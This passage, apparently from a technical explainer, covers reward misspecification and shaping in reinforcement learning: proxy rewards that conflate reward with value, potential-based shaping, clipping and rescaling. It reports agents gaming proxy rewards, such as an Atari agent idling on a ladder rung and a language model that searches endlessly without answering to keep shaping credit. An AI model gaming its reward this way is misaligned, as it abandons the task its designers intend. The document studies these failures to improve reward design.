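The agent maximises its undiscounted average reward per step over an endless run. Under the true reward, it should always move. If it does, it waits in the common state for 1/δ steps on average, spends one step at the instrumental goal, where it loses 1 unit of reward, then collects M and starts again.

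Suppose the designer's proxy is correct except that it assigns M/20 to the instrumental goal, where the true reward is −1. With M = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, a full cycle lasts 100 + 1 + 1 = 102 steps on average and earns a true reward of 999.

| Policy | True average reward | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 999/102 = 9.79 | 1,050/102 = 10.29 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal once there | −1 | 50 |
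| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |

These figures match the paper's formula for the best true average, δ(M − 1)/(1 + 2δ). The agent that maximises the proxy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, so its true average is −1. No policy can do worse, since −1 is the lowest reward in any state. The proxy reward at the terminal goal is still twenty times that at the instrumental goal, but the agent can collect it only once in 102 steps.

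The value of δ matters more than the size of M. With a proxy value of M/20, staying earns more under the proxy than always moving whenever δ is below 1/19, however large M is. At δ = 0.1, a cycle takes only 12 steps and always moving earns 87.5 per step under the proxy, which is more than staying earns, so the same mistaken reward does no harm.

Marklund and colleagues generalise from this proxy to any reward function that mixes up reward and value. The value V\* of a state here measures how much better off the agent is for starting there, counting everything that follows. With M = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the value of the instrumental goal is about 979 above that of the common state, since the 1,000 is only one step away, although its own reward is −1. A proxy "conflates" the two to degree β if, apart from a shift and a change of scale, it equals

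(1 − β) · R + β · V\*

for some β above 0 and at most 1. Theorem 1 of the paper concerns proxies whose degree of conflation never falls below some fixed positive number β₀. However small β₀ is, once M is large enough and δ small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average reward of −1. The proof shows that M > 9/β₀² and δ < β₀/3 are sufficient.

In the worked example, a mixture of 98% reward and 2% value puts the instrumental goal about 18.6 above the common state. An agent maximizing the mixture stays at the instrumental goal when this gap exceeds about 9.9, so the 2% mixture already produces the worst policy. The example reaches this result without meeting the proof's conditions, which require an M above 22,500 and a δ below 1/150, so those conditions are stricter than necessary. The threshold in this environment is a β of about 0.011, and the M/20 proxy corresponds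 to a β of about 0.052.

In the theorem, the degree of conflation is fixed first, and then an environment is chosen that is sensitive enough to it. The theorem therefore does not imply that the slightest conflation ruins the policy in a given environment. For example, with M = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, a β of 0.01 leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

### How slight is the error?

The bound keeps the loss in proportion to the error. A slight error can still lead to the worst possible policy, because "slight" here means small compared with M.

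The first inequality holds for averages as well as totals. In the example, F is zero except at the instrumental goal, where it raises the reward from −1 to the proxy value. An agent that stays there collects this error at every step, while one that always moves collects it once every 102 steps. The regret per step is therefore at most 101/102 of the error. The actual regret is 9.79 + 1 = 10.79 per step, so an error smaller than about 10.9 at the instrumental goal could not have caused it. This agrees with the proxy value above which staying earns more proxy reward per step than moving, which is about 9.9, or 10.9 above the true reward of −1.

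An error of 10.9 is about 1% of M, but it is more than the best policy's average reward of 9.79 per step. The M/20 proxy misstates the reward by 51, over five times that average. The relevant comparison is between the instrumental goal's 50 per step and the 9.79 per step that the agent can earn by doing what the designer wants. A designer who instead compares the 50 with the terminal goal's 1,000 will think the hint is modest.

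Marklund and colleagues give a reason to expect errors of this kind. A common way to learn a reward is to ask people which of two short stretches of behaviour they prefer, then fit a reward function assuming they judge only the rewards within each stretch. But people may also consider where each stretch leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this, and the comparisons are between single transitions from the same state, then with unlimited data the fitted reward equals V\* plus a constant, which corresponds to β = 1. In the three-state example, the resulting policy is then the worst possible for any M above roughly 1, provided δ is small. Longer stretches would give a mixture of reward and value.

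The paper's evidence from trained agents is suggestive but more limited. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, their agent stopped at the top rung and stayed there. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent could reach the true goal at most once, but it could stay on the top rung indefinitely. The learned reward was high for states from which people expected success, and the top rung was one of them.

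*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* names two properties that make an environment sensitive in this way. The agent can't often visit some states with high reward, and it can visit other states with high value but low reward as often as it likes. The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of R and V\*.

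### Large errors that do no harm

The bound limits how much damage an error of a given size can do, but even a large error can do none. In the three-state example, raising the terminal goal's proxy reward from 1,000 to 100,000 is an error of 99,000, but the optimal policy is still to keep moving. Raising the instrumental goal's reward from −1 to 10 is an error of only 11, and it produces the worst policy.

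The exact condition follows from comparing shaped returns. The truly optimal policy π\* remains optimal if, for every other policy π,

J_F(π) − J_F(π\*) ≤ J_R(π\*) − J_R(π)

The condition is that no other policy gains more in shaping reward, relative to π\*, than it gives up in true return. This always holds if 2ε/(1 − γ) is smaller than the gap in true return between π\* and the best non-optimal policy. When the errors are larger, whether it holds depends on which policies gain most from them. A bonus of 1,000 for completing the sub-task at the exit easily satisfies the condition, because only the policy the designer wants collects it. Potential-based shaping satisfies it at any size, since it adds the same total to every policy's return from a given starting state.

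Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, studied a related kind of error, in which the rewards are right but the agent's model of them is badly wrong. They begin with bandits, which are single-state decision problems where the agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms. In their first example, two arms pay 20 and 3. The agent assumes that the first arm pays three times as much as the second, so it estimates one number, θ, and predicts rewards of 3θ and θ. No θ fits both arms, and the best compromise, θ = 5.75, is wrong by 2.75 on each. But whatever mixture of the two arms the agent has tried, its least-squares estimate of θ lies between 3 and 6.7, so it always predicts a higher reward for the first arm and picks correctly.

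Their second example has true rewards of 20 and 18. Even the best compromise is now wrong by 8.5 on each arm, over four times the true difference of 2. The worst-case formula for a single choice would allow errors of that size to reverse the order, but they never do here because θ lies between 6.7 and 18, so it is again always positive. An agent that had tried only the second arm would predict 54 for the first, an overestimate of 34, and would still choose the better arm.

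Whether the error does harm depends on its direction. If the arms truly paid 18 and 20, the best compromise would be wrong by 10.5, not much more than before, but the model would still rank the first arm higher, so the agent would lose 2 on every choice. Banerjee and Gopalan show that, for this model, the error is harmless exactly when the first arm is better and both rewards are positive, or the second arm is better and both are negative.

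For linear models in general, their condition is that the fitted model must rank the truly best arm first for every possible distribution of the agent's trials among the arms. It is enough to check a finite number of fits. If the model has d parameters, one fits it separately to each set of d arms that determines the parameters exactly. If the best arm ranks first in all of these fits, it ranks first under every distribution. In the example, d is 1 and the two fits are 20/3 and 18.

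Because real observations are noisy, the guarantees also require that small changes to the true rewards not break the condition. Two standard algorithms then learn to choose well without modification. One usually picks the arm with the highest estimate, but explores at random with a probability that shrinks as 1/√t by round t. The other, LinUCB, adds an allowance for uncertainty to each estimate. Over T rounds, the total loss of either algorithm grows at most in proportion to √T, so the average loss per round tends to zero. Earlier worst-case results show that, for a given size of model error, LinUCB's loss grows in proportion to T on some problems. The two findings are compatible because those problems lie outside the region that Banerjee and Gopalan describe.

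Decision processes with several stages need a stronger condition, because an error at a later stage feeds into the estimates at earlier ones. Banerjee and Gopalan consider a learner that works backwards from the last stage and fits the value of each action by least squares, using data from a fixed policy. They require that whenever the fitted values for the next stage rank the best action first in every state, the fit for the current stage does so too. The best action then ranks first at every stage, from the last back to the first, even if the fitted values are far off. The requirement must also hold under small changes in how often each transition appears in the data. Under these conditions, with enough data, the learner finds an optimal or nearly optimal policy with high probability.

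This condition refers to the best action in every state, which the learner is trying to find. It can explain why an agent with poor estimates behaves well, but a designer cannot verify it in advance when the solution is unknown.

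## Which additions to the reward leave the optimal policy unchanged?

A designer can make a shaping reward safe without knowing the best policy, by refunding later whatever it charges now. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this works for any shaping reward of the form

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The potential Φ assigns each state a number, which the designer may choose freely. A common choice is minus the distance to the goal, so that a step towards the goal earns a bonus and a step away from it brings a penalty of about the same size. According to the theorem, a policy is optimal under R + F if and only if it is optimal under R.

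### Why the additions cancel

Take any path through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does the term for every later state except the last. What remains is

total shaping reward = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The first term shrinks to zero if the task never ends, γ is below 1, and Φ is bounded. If the task does end, the designer sets Φ to zero at the end, which makes the first term zero. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the distortion between any two policies is zero and the optimal policy doesn't change.

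The cancellation happens on each path separately, so it holds regardless of how the environment behaves or how the agent chooses its actions. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) point out in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that the argument also covers an agent that sees only part of the state.

Ng and colleagues originally proved this differently, by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of Bellman's equation and rearranging the terms to get Bellman's equation for the shaped reward. Shaping lowers the value of each state s by Φ(s) under every policy, including the optimal one, whose value becomes V\*(s) − Φ(s). A policy whose value is 0.1 below optimal under one reward is therefore also 0.1 below optimal under the other.

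### Refunds in the exit example

Suppose the agent is at the exit, and the designer subtracts 9 from its reward for each of the two steps away from it and adds nothing back on the return. The sub-task has a net gain of 16, but the penalties total 18, so its apparent gain is −2 and the agent finishes at once.

Now let Φ be 0 at the exit, −9 one step out and −18 two steps out. Each step out still subtracts 9 from the reward, but each step back now adds 9, so the four shaping rewards sum to zero. The apparent gain is 16 again, and the agent does the sub-task.

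With discounting, equal refunds are no longer enough, because they arrive later than the charges. At γ = 0.99, two charges of 9 followed by two refunds of 9 leave a distortion of 0.36, and at γ = 0.9 they leave 3.25. The factor γ in the formula corrects for this:

| Step | Charge with no refund, γ = 1 | Potential-based, γ = 1 | Potential-based, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step out | −9 | −9 | −8.91 |
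| Second step out | −9 | −9 | −8.82 |
| First step back | 0 | +9 | +9.09 |
| Second step back | 0 | +9 | +9.00 |
| Discounted total | −18 | 0 | 0 |

The same cancellation means that potential-based shaping cannot correct a wrong reward. If the designer gives the state "sub-task done" a potential of 20, the agent gains 20 when it completes the sub-task and loses the 20 again when it finishes the whole task. An agent that skips the sub-task because R undervalues it will therefore still skip it.

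### What the converse rules out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. They found that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, "any other transformation may yield suboptimal policies" unless the designer assumes more about the environment. So for every F that is not potential-based, there is some environment in which F changes the optimal policy, though F may do no harm in the designer's own environment.

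Without discounting, if F adds up to the same total along every route from a given state to the end of the task, and this holds for every state, then F is potential-based, since Φ(s) can be minus that total. So if F is not potential-based, some state has two routes to the end whose totals differ, say by k. In an environment where the agent's only decision is between those two routes, and the route with the smaller total has the higher true return by k/2, adding F makes the other route optimal.

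The unrefunded charge at the exit has k = 18. A designer can use it safely if they know that the net gain is larger than 18, but otherwise they have no guarantee.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2023) lists potential-based shaping alongside other changes to the reward that leave the optimal policy unchanged. One is multiplying every reward by the same positive number, which scales all returns equally. Another is moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same, such as giving a guaranteed 15 instead of an even chance of 30 or nothing. Both preserve the ranking of all policies by expected return.

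Rewards in their widest class preserve only which actions are optimal. To build such a reward, a designer picks any number Ψ(s) for each state, then sets the rewards so that the immediate reward plus γ times the expected Ψ of the next state equals Ψ(s) for optimal actions and is less than Ψ(s) for all others. The earlier, harmless bonus of 1,000 for completing the sub-task belongs to this class. Designers have to know the optimal actions to build a reward this way, whereas they can use potential-based shaping before they have solved the problem.

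### Where the episode ends

The proof left a term γᴺΦ(s_N), which vanishes at the end of a task only if the potential there is zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which a nonzero potential changes the optimal policy. From a state with potential 0, an agent can move to one of two terminal states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent picks the terminal state with a reward of 0 whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

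The original penalty of 5 per step can be understood this way too. Suppose the agent at the exit has 10 units of battery charge, each step uses one unit, and Φ is 5 times the remaining charge. With γ = 1, every step then has a shaping reward of −5. If the agent keeps its final potential, it skips the sub-task, as before. If the potential drops to zero at the end, finishing at once gives a shaping reward of −50, while doing the sub-task gives −20 over its steps and −30 at the finish. The totals are equal, so shaping no longer affects the choice and the agent does the sub-task. The original penalty was therefore potential-based except that it left out the final drop to zero.

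Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last shaping reward to zero, but the total then depends on the potential of the second-to-last state, which can differ between endings just as much. His 2017 solution sets the potential itself to zero wherever an episode stops. The same state keeps its usual potential in episodes that pass through it without stopping.

"Wherever an episode stops" includes time limits. Many training programs end an episode after a fixed number of steps, when the agent may be in any state. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not set the potential to zero at their limit of 324 steps, but they calculated the resulting error. With γ = 0.99, the leftover term is at most about 4% of the largest potential, so it can change the difference between two policies by at most 8% of that potential. Without discounting, the leftover term is the full potential of the final state.

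A language-model experiment comes close to the same failure. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on tasks divided into requirements, some of which depend on others. The potential is a weighted share of the requirements the agent has met so far, between 0 and 1, and the agent receives the change in this share as reward at each step. A separate language model reads each recorded attempt and marks which requirements each step met, broke or repaired.

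In one task from Chen and colleagues, a model answers questions with a search tool. Finding each necessary fact raises the potential, and the model keeps that gain when the episode ends. When they trained the model with this shaping and no other incentive to commit to an answer, accuracy peaked early. From training step 330, the model made three searches for every validation question and scored 0%. They explain that a model can retain most of the potential by searching without answering.

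A correct answer would still have raised the potential and earned the task's own reward, so the result does not prove that the optimal policy had changed. But if the potential had dropped to zero at the end, the agent could not have kept any credit for merely searching. Chen and colleagues instead added a bonus for answering and a penalty for never answering. With these, the model reached 41.6%, compared with 39.5% for a model trained without shaping. In some runs on a shopping task, they did adjust the reward at the agent's last turn so that the shaped rewards added up to the task's own return.

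### Clipped and changing potentials

The cancellation also fails if the designer limits the size of each shaping reward. In most of their runs, Chen and colleagues limited each change in potential to between -0.3 and 0.3, to keep the shaping on a scale comparable to the final reward. They give an example of a cycle where, under this limit, the agent gains 0.3 each time it completes the cycle. Clipping the whole reward causes further problems.

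The example has three requirements in a chain, all met, so the potential is 1. The agent breaks the one on which the others depend. That requirement now counts for nothing, and the other two count for 0.37 and 0.14 of their usual weight, depending on how far they are from the break. The potential falls to 0.17. The agent then repairs the requirement in one step and meets it again in another:

| Event | Potential afterwards | Change | Reward after clipping |
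|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement broken | 0.17 | −0.83 | −0.30 |
| Requirement repaired | 0.67 | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| Requirement met again | 1.00 | +0.33 | +0.30 |
| Total | | 0 | +0.30 |

The agent is back where it started but has gained 0.3, because the limit reduced the large loss by more than it reduced the two smaller gains. If the agent repairs the requirement and meets it again in a single step, it gains only 0.3 for both, so the cycle has no net gain.

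Clipping can make a sub-task look less worthwhile in the same way, when the losses are small and the reward that offsets them is large. In the exit example, suppose the potential is −9 one step out and stays at −18 from the far end until the agent is back at the exit. The agent loses 9 twice and should regain 18 in one step. A limit of 9 halves that reward, so the apparent gain of the sub-task falls from 16 to 7. If the sub-task's net gain were less than 9, the agent would skip it.

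Chen and colleagues examined 57,600 recorded attempts from three training runs on simulated household tasks to check whether their agents learned to exploit the cycle. Between 1.2% and 1.5% of the attempts contained a cycle of breaking and repairing. The share rose from 0.6–0.7% at the beginning to a peak of 1.6–2.3% in the middle, then fell to 1.0–1.6% by the end. Clipping reduced the reward by a net average of 0.003 to 0.004 per attempt. So there is no sign that these agents exploited the cycle, though Chen and colleagues do not claim that the clipped reward preserves the optimal policy.

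The greater harm in Chen and colleagues' experiments seems to have come from useful steps that earned too little. In one recorded shopping episode, the agent opened the right product page and met six of eight requirements at once. The potential rose by 0.75, but the limit on shaping reduced the agent's reward to 0.3. Choosing the package size afterwards met one requirement and earned the full 0.125. A small model trained on this shopping task with the limit of 0.3 completed 63.0% of purchases correctly, compared with 65.9% without shaping and 67.7% with a limit of 1, which never cuts anything off. A second run with the limit of 0.3 reached 63.2%, so the low figure is probably not an accident of one run. The exact differences are less certain, because Chen and colleagues compared these settings on the same tasks that they used to report the results.

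Potentials that change during training need similar care. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) notes that the classical guarantee applies to a fixed potential. If the designer halves every potential while the agent is at the far end of the sub-task, the agent has lost 18 in shaping reward and regains only 9. The sum still cancels if each gain is calculated from the old potential at which the agent took the loss. A program that stores past experience and recalculates its rewards has to keep track of those old values.

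### Why a learner can still skip the sub-task

Even when none of these errors occurs, the theorem only compares finished policies. It doesn't guarantee that a learner will find the best one in the time available. Wiewiora's 2003 note, "Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent", explains how shaping affects learning.

Imagine two learners that go through the same experience and keep an estimate Q(s, a) of what each action is worth. Learner A trains on the shaped reward. Learner B trains on the true reward, but each of its initial estimates is higher by Φ(s). After each step, a learner of this type corrects its estimate in proportion to an error. For A, the error is

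r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q_A(s′, ·) − Q_A(s, a)

where r is the true reward and s′ the next state. Grouping each potential with the estimate for the same state gives

r + γ max [Q_A(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q_A(s, a) + Φ(s)]

which is exactly B's error. Both learners therefore make the same corrections, and B's estimates always stay above A's by Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, the two learners rank the actions in the same order and make the same choices. Potential-based shaping is thus equivalent to a set of initial guesses about the value of each state.

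The potentials may be poor guesses of the states' values. In the exit example with refunds, they are −9 and −18 for states worth 27 and 28. Suppose a learner starts with all estimates at zero and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The first time it steps out, it loses 1 for the step and 9 in shaping, which can lower its estimate for stepping out to as little as −10. Finishing earns 10, so the learner will usually finish at once, even though the optimal policy still includes the sub-task. This continues until random exploration has taken it out and all the way back often enough for the later refunds and the final 30 to raise its estimate of the first step.

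The best guess is the true value, Φ = V\*. Stepping out then earns −1 + 27 − 26 = 0, as does every other step of the optimal path. Finishing without the sub-task earns 10 − 26 = −16, the negative of the regret, so the learner can tell from a single reward that it has made a mistake. Both potentials leave the optimal policy unchanged, but learning is easy with the one based on V\* and hard with the other.

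How well even a perfect potential works depends on the learner's initial estimates. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with Φ = V\* on a 25 by 25 grid where only the move into the goal has a true reward. With all initial estimates at −1 or at +1, the agents did not converge within 100,000 training steps. If the estimates start too high, the agent tries every action in every state before it settles. If they start too low, the first action it tries looks better than the untried ones, so the agent repeats it even if it is poor. Starting at zero worked much better, though performance still took a while to stabilise.

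Müller and Kudenko also show that the shaping reward can be negative even when the agent makes progress. If the potential rises from 50 to 50.4 at γ = 0.99, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 50.4 − 50, or about −0.1. The agent recovers this loss later, but early in training it responds to the immediate loss.

Müller and Kudenko suggest adding a constant to the potential of every state except the terminal ones. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged but raises or lowers the reward of every ordinary step, so a designer can match those rewards to the learner's initial estimates. However, it also changes the reward for ending the episode. In the exit example with γ = 0.99, a constant potential of −100 cancels the true penalty of 1 per step, so each step of walking has a reward of 0. Finishing earns an extra 100, which brings its reward to 110 immediately or 130 after the sub-task. The 130 comes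 four steps later and is discounted to 124.9, so the sub-task still leads by 14.9, as it does under the true reward. But a learner that has seen only the quick finish estimates its value at 110, and everything else it has tried has given a reward of 0. Müller and Kudenko warn that agents may concentrate on reaching any ending, or on avoiding all of them, depending on the sign of the constant.

### Experiments with distance potentials

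Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured such effects in a series of preregistered experiments. Their agent starts in one corner of a small grid and has to reach the opposite corner. A line of wall or lava with a single opening crosses the grid, and the layout changes every episode. The agent has no memory and sees only a window of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 squares. Stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward.

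They compared training without shaping against two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest path through the opening. Each combination had ten runs of 3 million steps with PPO, a standard training algorithm. The table gives the success rate, from 0 to 1, averaged over all of training, and in brackets the number of the ten runs that never learned the task.

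| Barrier and window | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 (0) | 0.90 (0) | 0.88 (0) |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 (0) | 0.82 (0) | 0.65 (3) |
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 (1) | 0.45 (3) | 0.84 (0) |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 (2) | 0.45 (1) | 0.79 (0) |

Like the sub-task at the exit, going round through the opening may require the agent to move away from the goal before reaching it. The straight-line potential penalizes such moves and gives back the lost reward afterwards. With lava and the larger window, agents trained on this potential ran out of time without crossing the line in 23% of episodes, compared with 6% for those trained on the shortest-path potential. The crossing was worth the same under both potentials, but only the shortest-path potential rewarded each step on the way to the opening.

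A control condition gave the straight-line bonus for progress but no penalty for moving away, much like the reward for the circling bicycle. None of its 20 runs learned either task. So even a potential that helps little is far better than a bonus with no penalty for moving away.

The rule that makes the guarantee hold at terminal states had a harmful side effect. Both distance potentials are negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, where they must be zero. Stepping into lava therefore raises the potential to zero at once and gives the agent a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, this reward is about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping reward is the same whether the agent dies or succeeds, so a perfect optimiser would never choose the lava. An agent early in training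 might, and in the first 500,000 steps with the larger window, 53% of episodes with the straight-line potential ended in lava, compared with 29% for the shortest-path potential and 22.5% without shaping.

The three failed runs with the wall and the smaller window, in which the agents went round in loops until time ran out, are harder to explain. Their undiscounted training reward was 2.51 to 2.77 per episode, compared with 2.11 to 2.14 for reaching the goal, so a designer who plotted that total would have seen failure score better than success. This happens because a negative potential adds a little reward at every step, even one that gets nowhere. At γ = 0.99, for example, standing still at a potential of −1 earns 0.01. With discounting, these additions cancel along with the rest of the shaping reward.

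Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the reward for standing still caused the loops. To test this, they added 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state, which turned that reward into a small penalty. Two of ten new runs still never learned, so the reward for standing still cannot be the only cause. They suggest that value estimates may be harder to learn when the potential depends on parts of the map the agent cannot see, or that the program's automatic rescaling of rewards interferes, but they tested neither idea. With only ten runs per condition, three failures versus none is also weak evidence that shaping caused the failures.

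Jeon, Heim and colleagues ran a larger test, with less dramatic results, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to run, with a basic reward for following speed commands and moving smoothly. They compared this reward alone with two shaped versions. One added direct rewards for an upright body, a suitable height and symmetrical joints, and the other used the same three quantities as potentials. Each version had ten training runs, with 4,096 simulated robots in parallel and 1,000 rounds of updates, and they judged all three by the basic reward only.

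The potentials made learning only marginally faster. Their main advantage was that the results depended much less on the weights the designer chose for the shaping terms. We would expect this from the theorem, since the optimal policy depends on the weight given to a direct reward but not on the weight given to a potential.

However, their version did not strictly meet the conditions. Training was unstable with the factor γ in the shaping formula, so they left it out and used Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), while the learner still discounted at 0.99. This adds (1 − γ)Φ(next state) to the correct form at each step. The robot therefore received an addition that leaves the optimal policy unchanged, plus a direct shaping reward at a hundredth of its usual strength. Ignoring episodes that end in a fall, the designer would need about a hundred times the weight for this extra term to change the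 optimal policy as much as the direct reward would.

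## What do clipping, rescaling and discounting do to costly sub-tasks?

Potential-based shaping is safe because it adds the same total to every path. Designers also rescale rewards, shift them by a constant, clip them to fixed limits or lower the discount factor, all without this guarantee. They often do so for practical reasons, such as keeping the numbers in a range that a neural network can handle. The table shows how these changes affect the choice facing the agent at the exit, which can finish at once for a reward of 10, or take four steps at −1 each and then finish for 30. γ is 1 except in the last row.

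| Change to the reward | Finish at once | Do the sub-task first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 26 |
| Multiply every reward by 0.1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Divide only the final rewards by 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Subtract 5 from every reward | 5 | 1 |
| Clip every reward to between −1 and 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Take the square root of every reward, keeping its sign | 3.16 | 1.48 |
| Discount at γ = 0.8 | 10 | 9.34 |

In the last four rows, the agent earns more in training by finishing at once, and its regret is 16 each time.

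### Multiplying and shifting

Rescaling only part of the reward can change the order of the policies, although multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not. If the designer divides the final rewards by 5 but leaves the cost of a step at 1, both paths return 2. Multiplying everything by 5 then gives final rewards of 10 and 30 and a cost of 5 per step. This is the original problem with an added penalty of 4 per step, which is the switching point found earlier. A designer could do this by accident when scaling a task score to a convenient range and forgetting to rescale the step cost.

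Subtracting a constant c from every reward lowers the return from finishing at once by c, because that path contains one reward, and the return from the longer path by 5c, because it contains five. The apparent gain of the sub-task is therefore 16 − 4c, the same as under a penalty of c per step.

Adding a constant has the opposite effect and can make the agent avoid finishing, as the per-step bonus did in the grid world with two exits. Adding 2 to every reward changes the reward for each step from −1 to 1, so without discounting the agent does best by walking forever. At γ = 0.99, walking forever gives a discounted return of 100, while finishing after the sub-task gives 32.

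The same shift is harmless if all paths from a state have the same length. Suppose every episode lasts five moves from the exit, so an agent that finishes on the first move gets a true reward of 0 on each of the other four. Subtracting 5 from all five rewards gives 10 − 25 = −15 for finishing at once and 26 − 25 = 1 for the sub-task. The difference is still 16. In a task that never ends, the shift changes every policy's discounted return by the same amount, c/(1 − γ).

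A learned reward can be too high or too low by a constant without anyone noticing. The method described earlier for learning a reward from people's choices assumes that people compare the total rewards of two equally long stretches of behaviour. A constant adds the same amount to both totals, so the choices contain no information about it. If the learned reward is 5 too low everywhere, the agent at the exit skips the sub-task, and if it is 2 too high, the agent walks forever, yet both rewards fit the data as well as the correct one. When Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested this method in episodic grid worlds in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, it performed catastrophically unless they corrected for the problem, whether the preferences came from people or from a simulation.

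One correction is to treat the task as continuing after it ends. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) proposes adding endless transitions from the final state to itself, each with a reward of 0. Every task then has infinite length, and the zero rewards determine the constant.

Shifting rewards by a constant can disrupt learning even when it doesn't change the optimal policy. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained agents to defend a simulated network of 10 machines in episodes of exactly 100 steps. The agent earned 1 for each step on which the attacker controlled no machines and 0 otherwise. They then shifted both rewards by constants between −1.5 and +0.5. Because the episodes had a fixed length, these shifts couldn't change which policy was best, but at first they changed performance considerably.

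Bates and colleagues traced this to the training program, a standard version of PPO in which updates to the policy and to the value estimates share one limit on their size. A shift makes the values large, so the value updates use most of the limit, leaving little for the policy. They gave the policy and value networks separate limits and tuned some other settings, and most of the differences disappeared. In the simplest setting, all 25 runs found the optimal policy at every shift. In the hardest setting, the shift of −1.5 still left about 5 machines compromised on average, compared with 2 to 2.7 for the other shifts.

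### Clipping

Clipping replaces any reward above an upper limit with that limit, and any reward below a lower limit with the lower one. With limits of −1 and 1, the agent at the exit gets 1 for finishing, whether or not it has done the sub-task. Each step still gives a reward of −1, because that is within the limits. Finishing at once therefore gives a return of 1, while the longer path gives −4 + 1 = −3.

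Clipping changes the reward by −9 on the short path and −29 on the long one, so the distortion is 20, the same as for the penalty of 5 per step. But clipping can do more harm than that penalty. A large enough final reward would outweigh any fixed penalty, whereas an agent with clipped rewards would skip the sub-task even if it led to a final reward of a million, because it would still receive only 1.

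The limits need not be very wide to avoid this. If the upper limit L is between 10 and 30, finishing at once still returns 10 and the sub-task returns L − 4, so the agent does the sub-task whenever L is above 14. Dividing every reward by 30 would also bring them all between −1 and 1, and the sub-task would still have the higher return, 0.87 compared with 0.33. However, a designer can only choose that divisor after finding out how large the rewards are.

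Clipping became well known through its use on Atari games, where the size of rewards varies widely. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues trained a learner called DQN, or deep Q-network, on dozens of these games with the same training settings. A point in *Pong* is worth 1, while a ghost in *Ms. Pac-Man* can be worth 1,600, so they clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) pointed out that the agent then maximises how often it scores rather than how many points it earns. They considered this a good rule of thumb for Atari but thought it would not carry over to other problems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the warning for economics, where the size of a gain usually matters.

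van Hasselt and colleagues compared the clipped learner with one that received the true scores. In *Time Pilot*, a shooting game, the agent can destroy a mothership to earn many points and advance to the next level. The agent trained on clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, while the other learned to go for the mothership quickly.

In *Time Pilot*, the clipped agent scored more in the long run because its strategy was safer, even though it seemed to skip a worthwhile sub-task. van Hasselt and colleagues partly attribute this to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents ignore anything more than a dozen or so seconds ahead. The game is therefore evidence that clipping changes behaviour, but not that it lowers the score. *Ms. Pac-Man* is a better example of clipping lowering the score. The clipped agent valued ghosts no more than pellets, which are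 worth much less, while the agent trained on true scores hunted ghosts and scored higher.

Later experiments suggest that the effect of clipping depends on what the limits cut off. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a small language model on school mathematics with a learned reward for each step of reasoning. Accuracy was 57% with limits of −1 and 1, 52% with limits of −10 and 10, and 58% with no limits. Since accuracy neither rose nor fell steadily as the limits widened, the paper treats clipping as a secondary choice. Clipping can also reward an agent for going round in a circle, as it did when Chen and colleagues clipped changes in potential.

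Clipping only the penalties can help an agent learn a costly sub-task. In *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026) trained simulated robots to reach a position and hold it, penalizing the square of their speed. The robots included an arm and a two-part pendulum that has to swing itself upright. The table gives the longest time each of these two held its position in an illustrative run.

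| Speed penalty | Pendulum | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 s | 14.6 s |
| Full weight, no cap | 0.02 s | 0.01 s |
| Full weight, squared speed capped at 4 | 5.7 s | 9.5 s |

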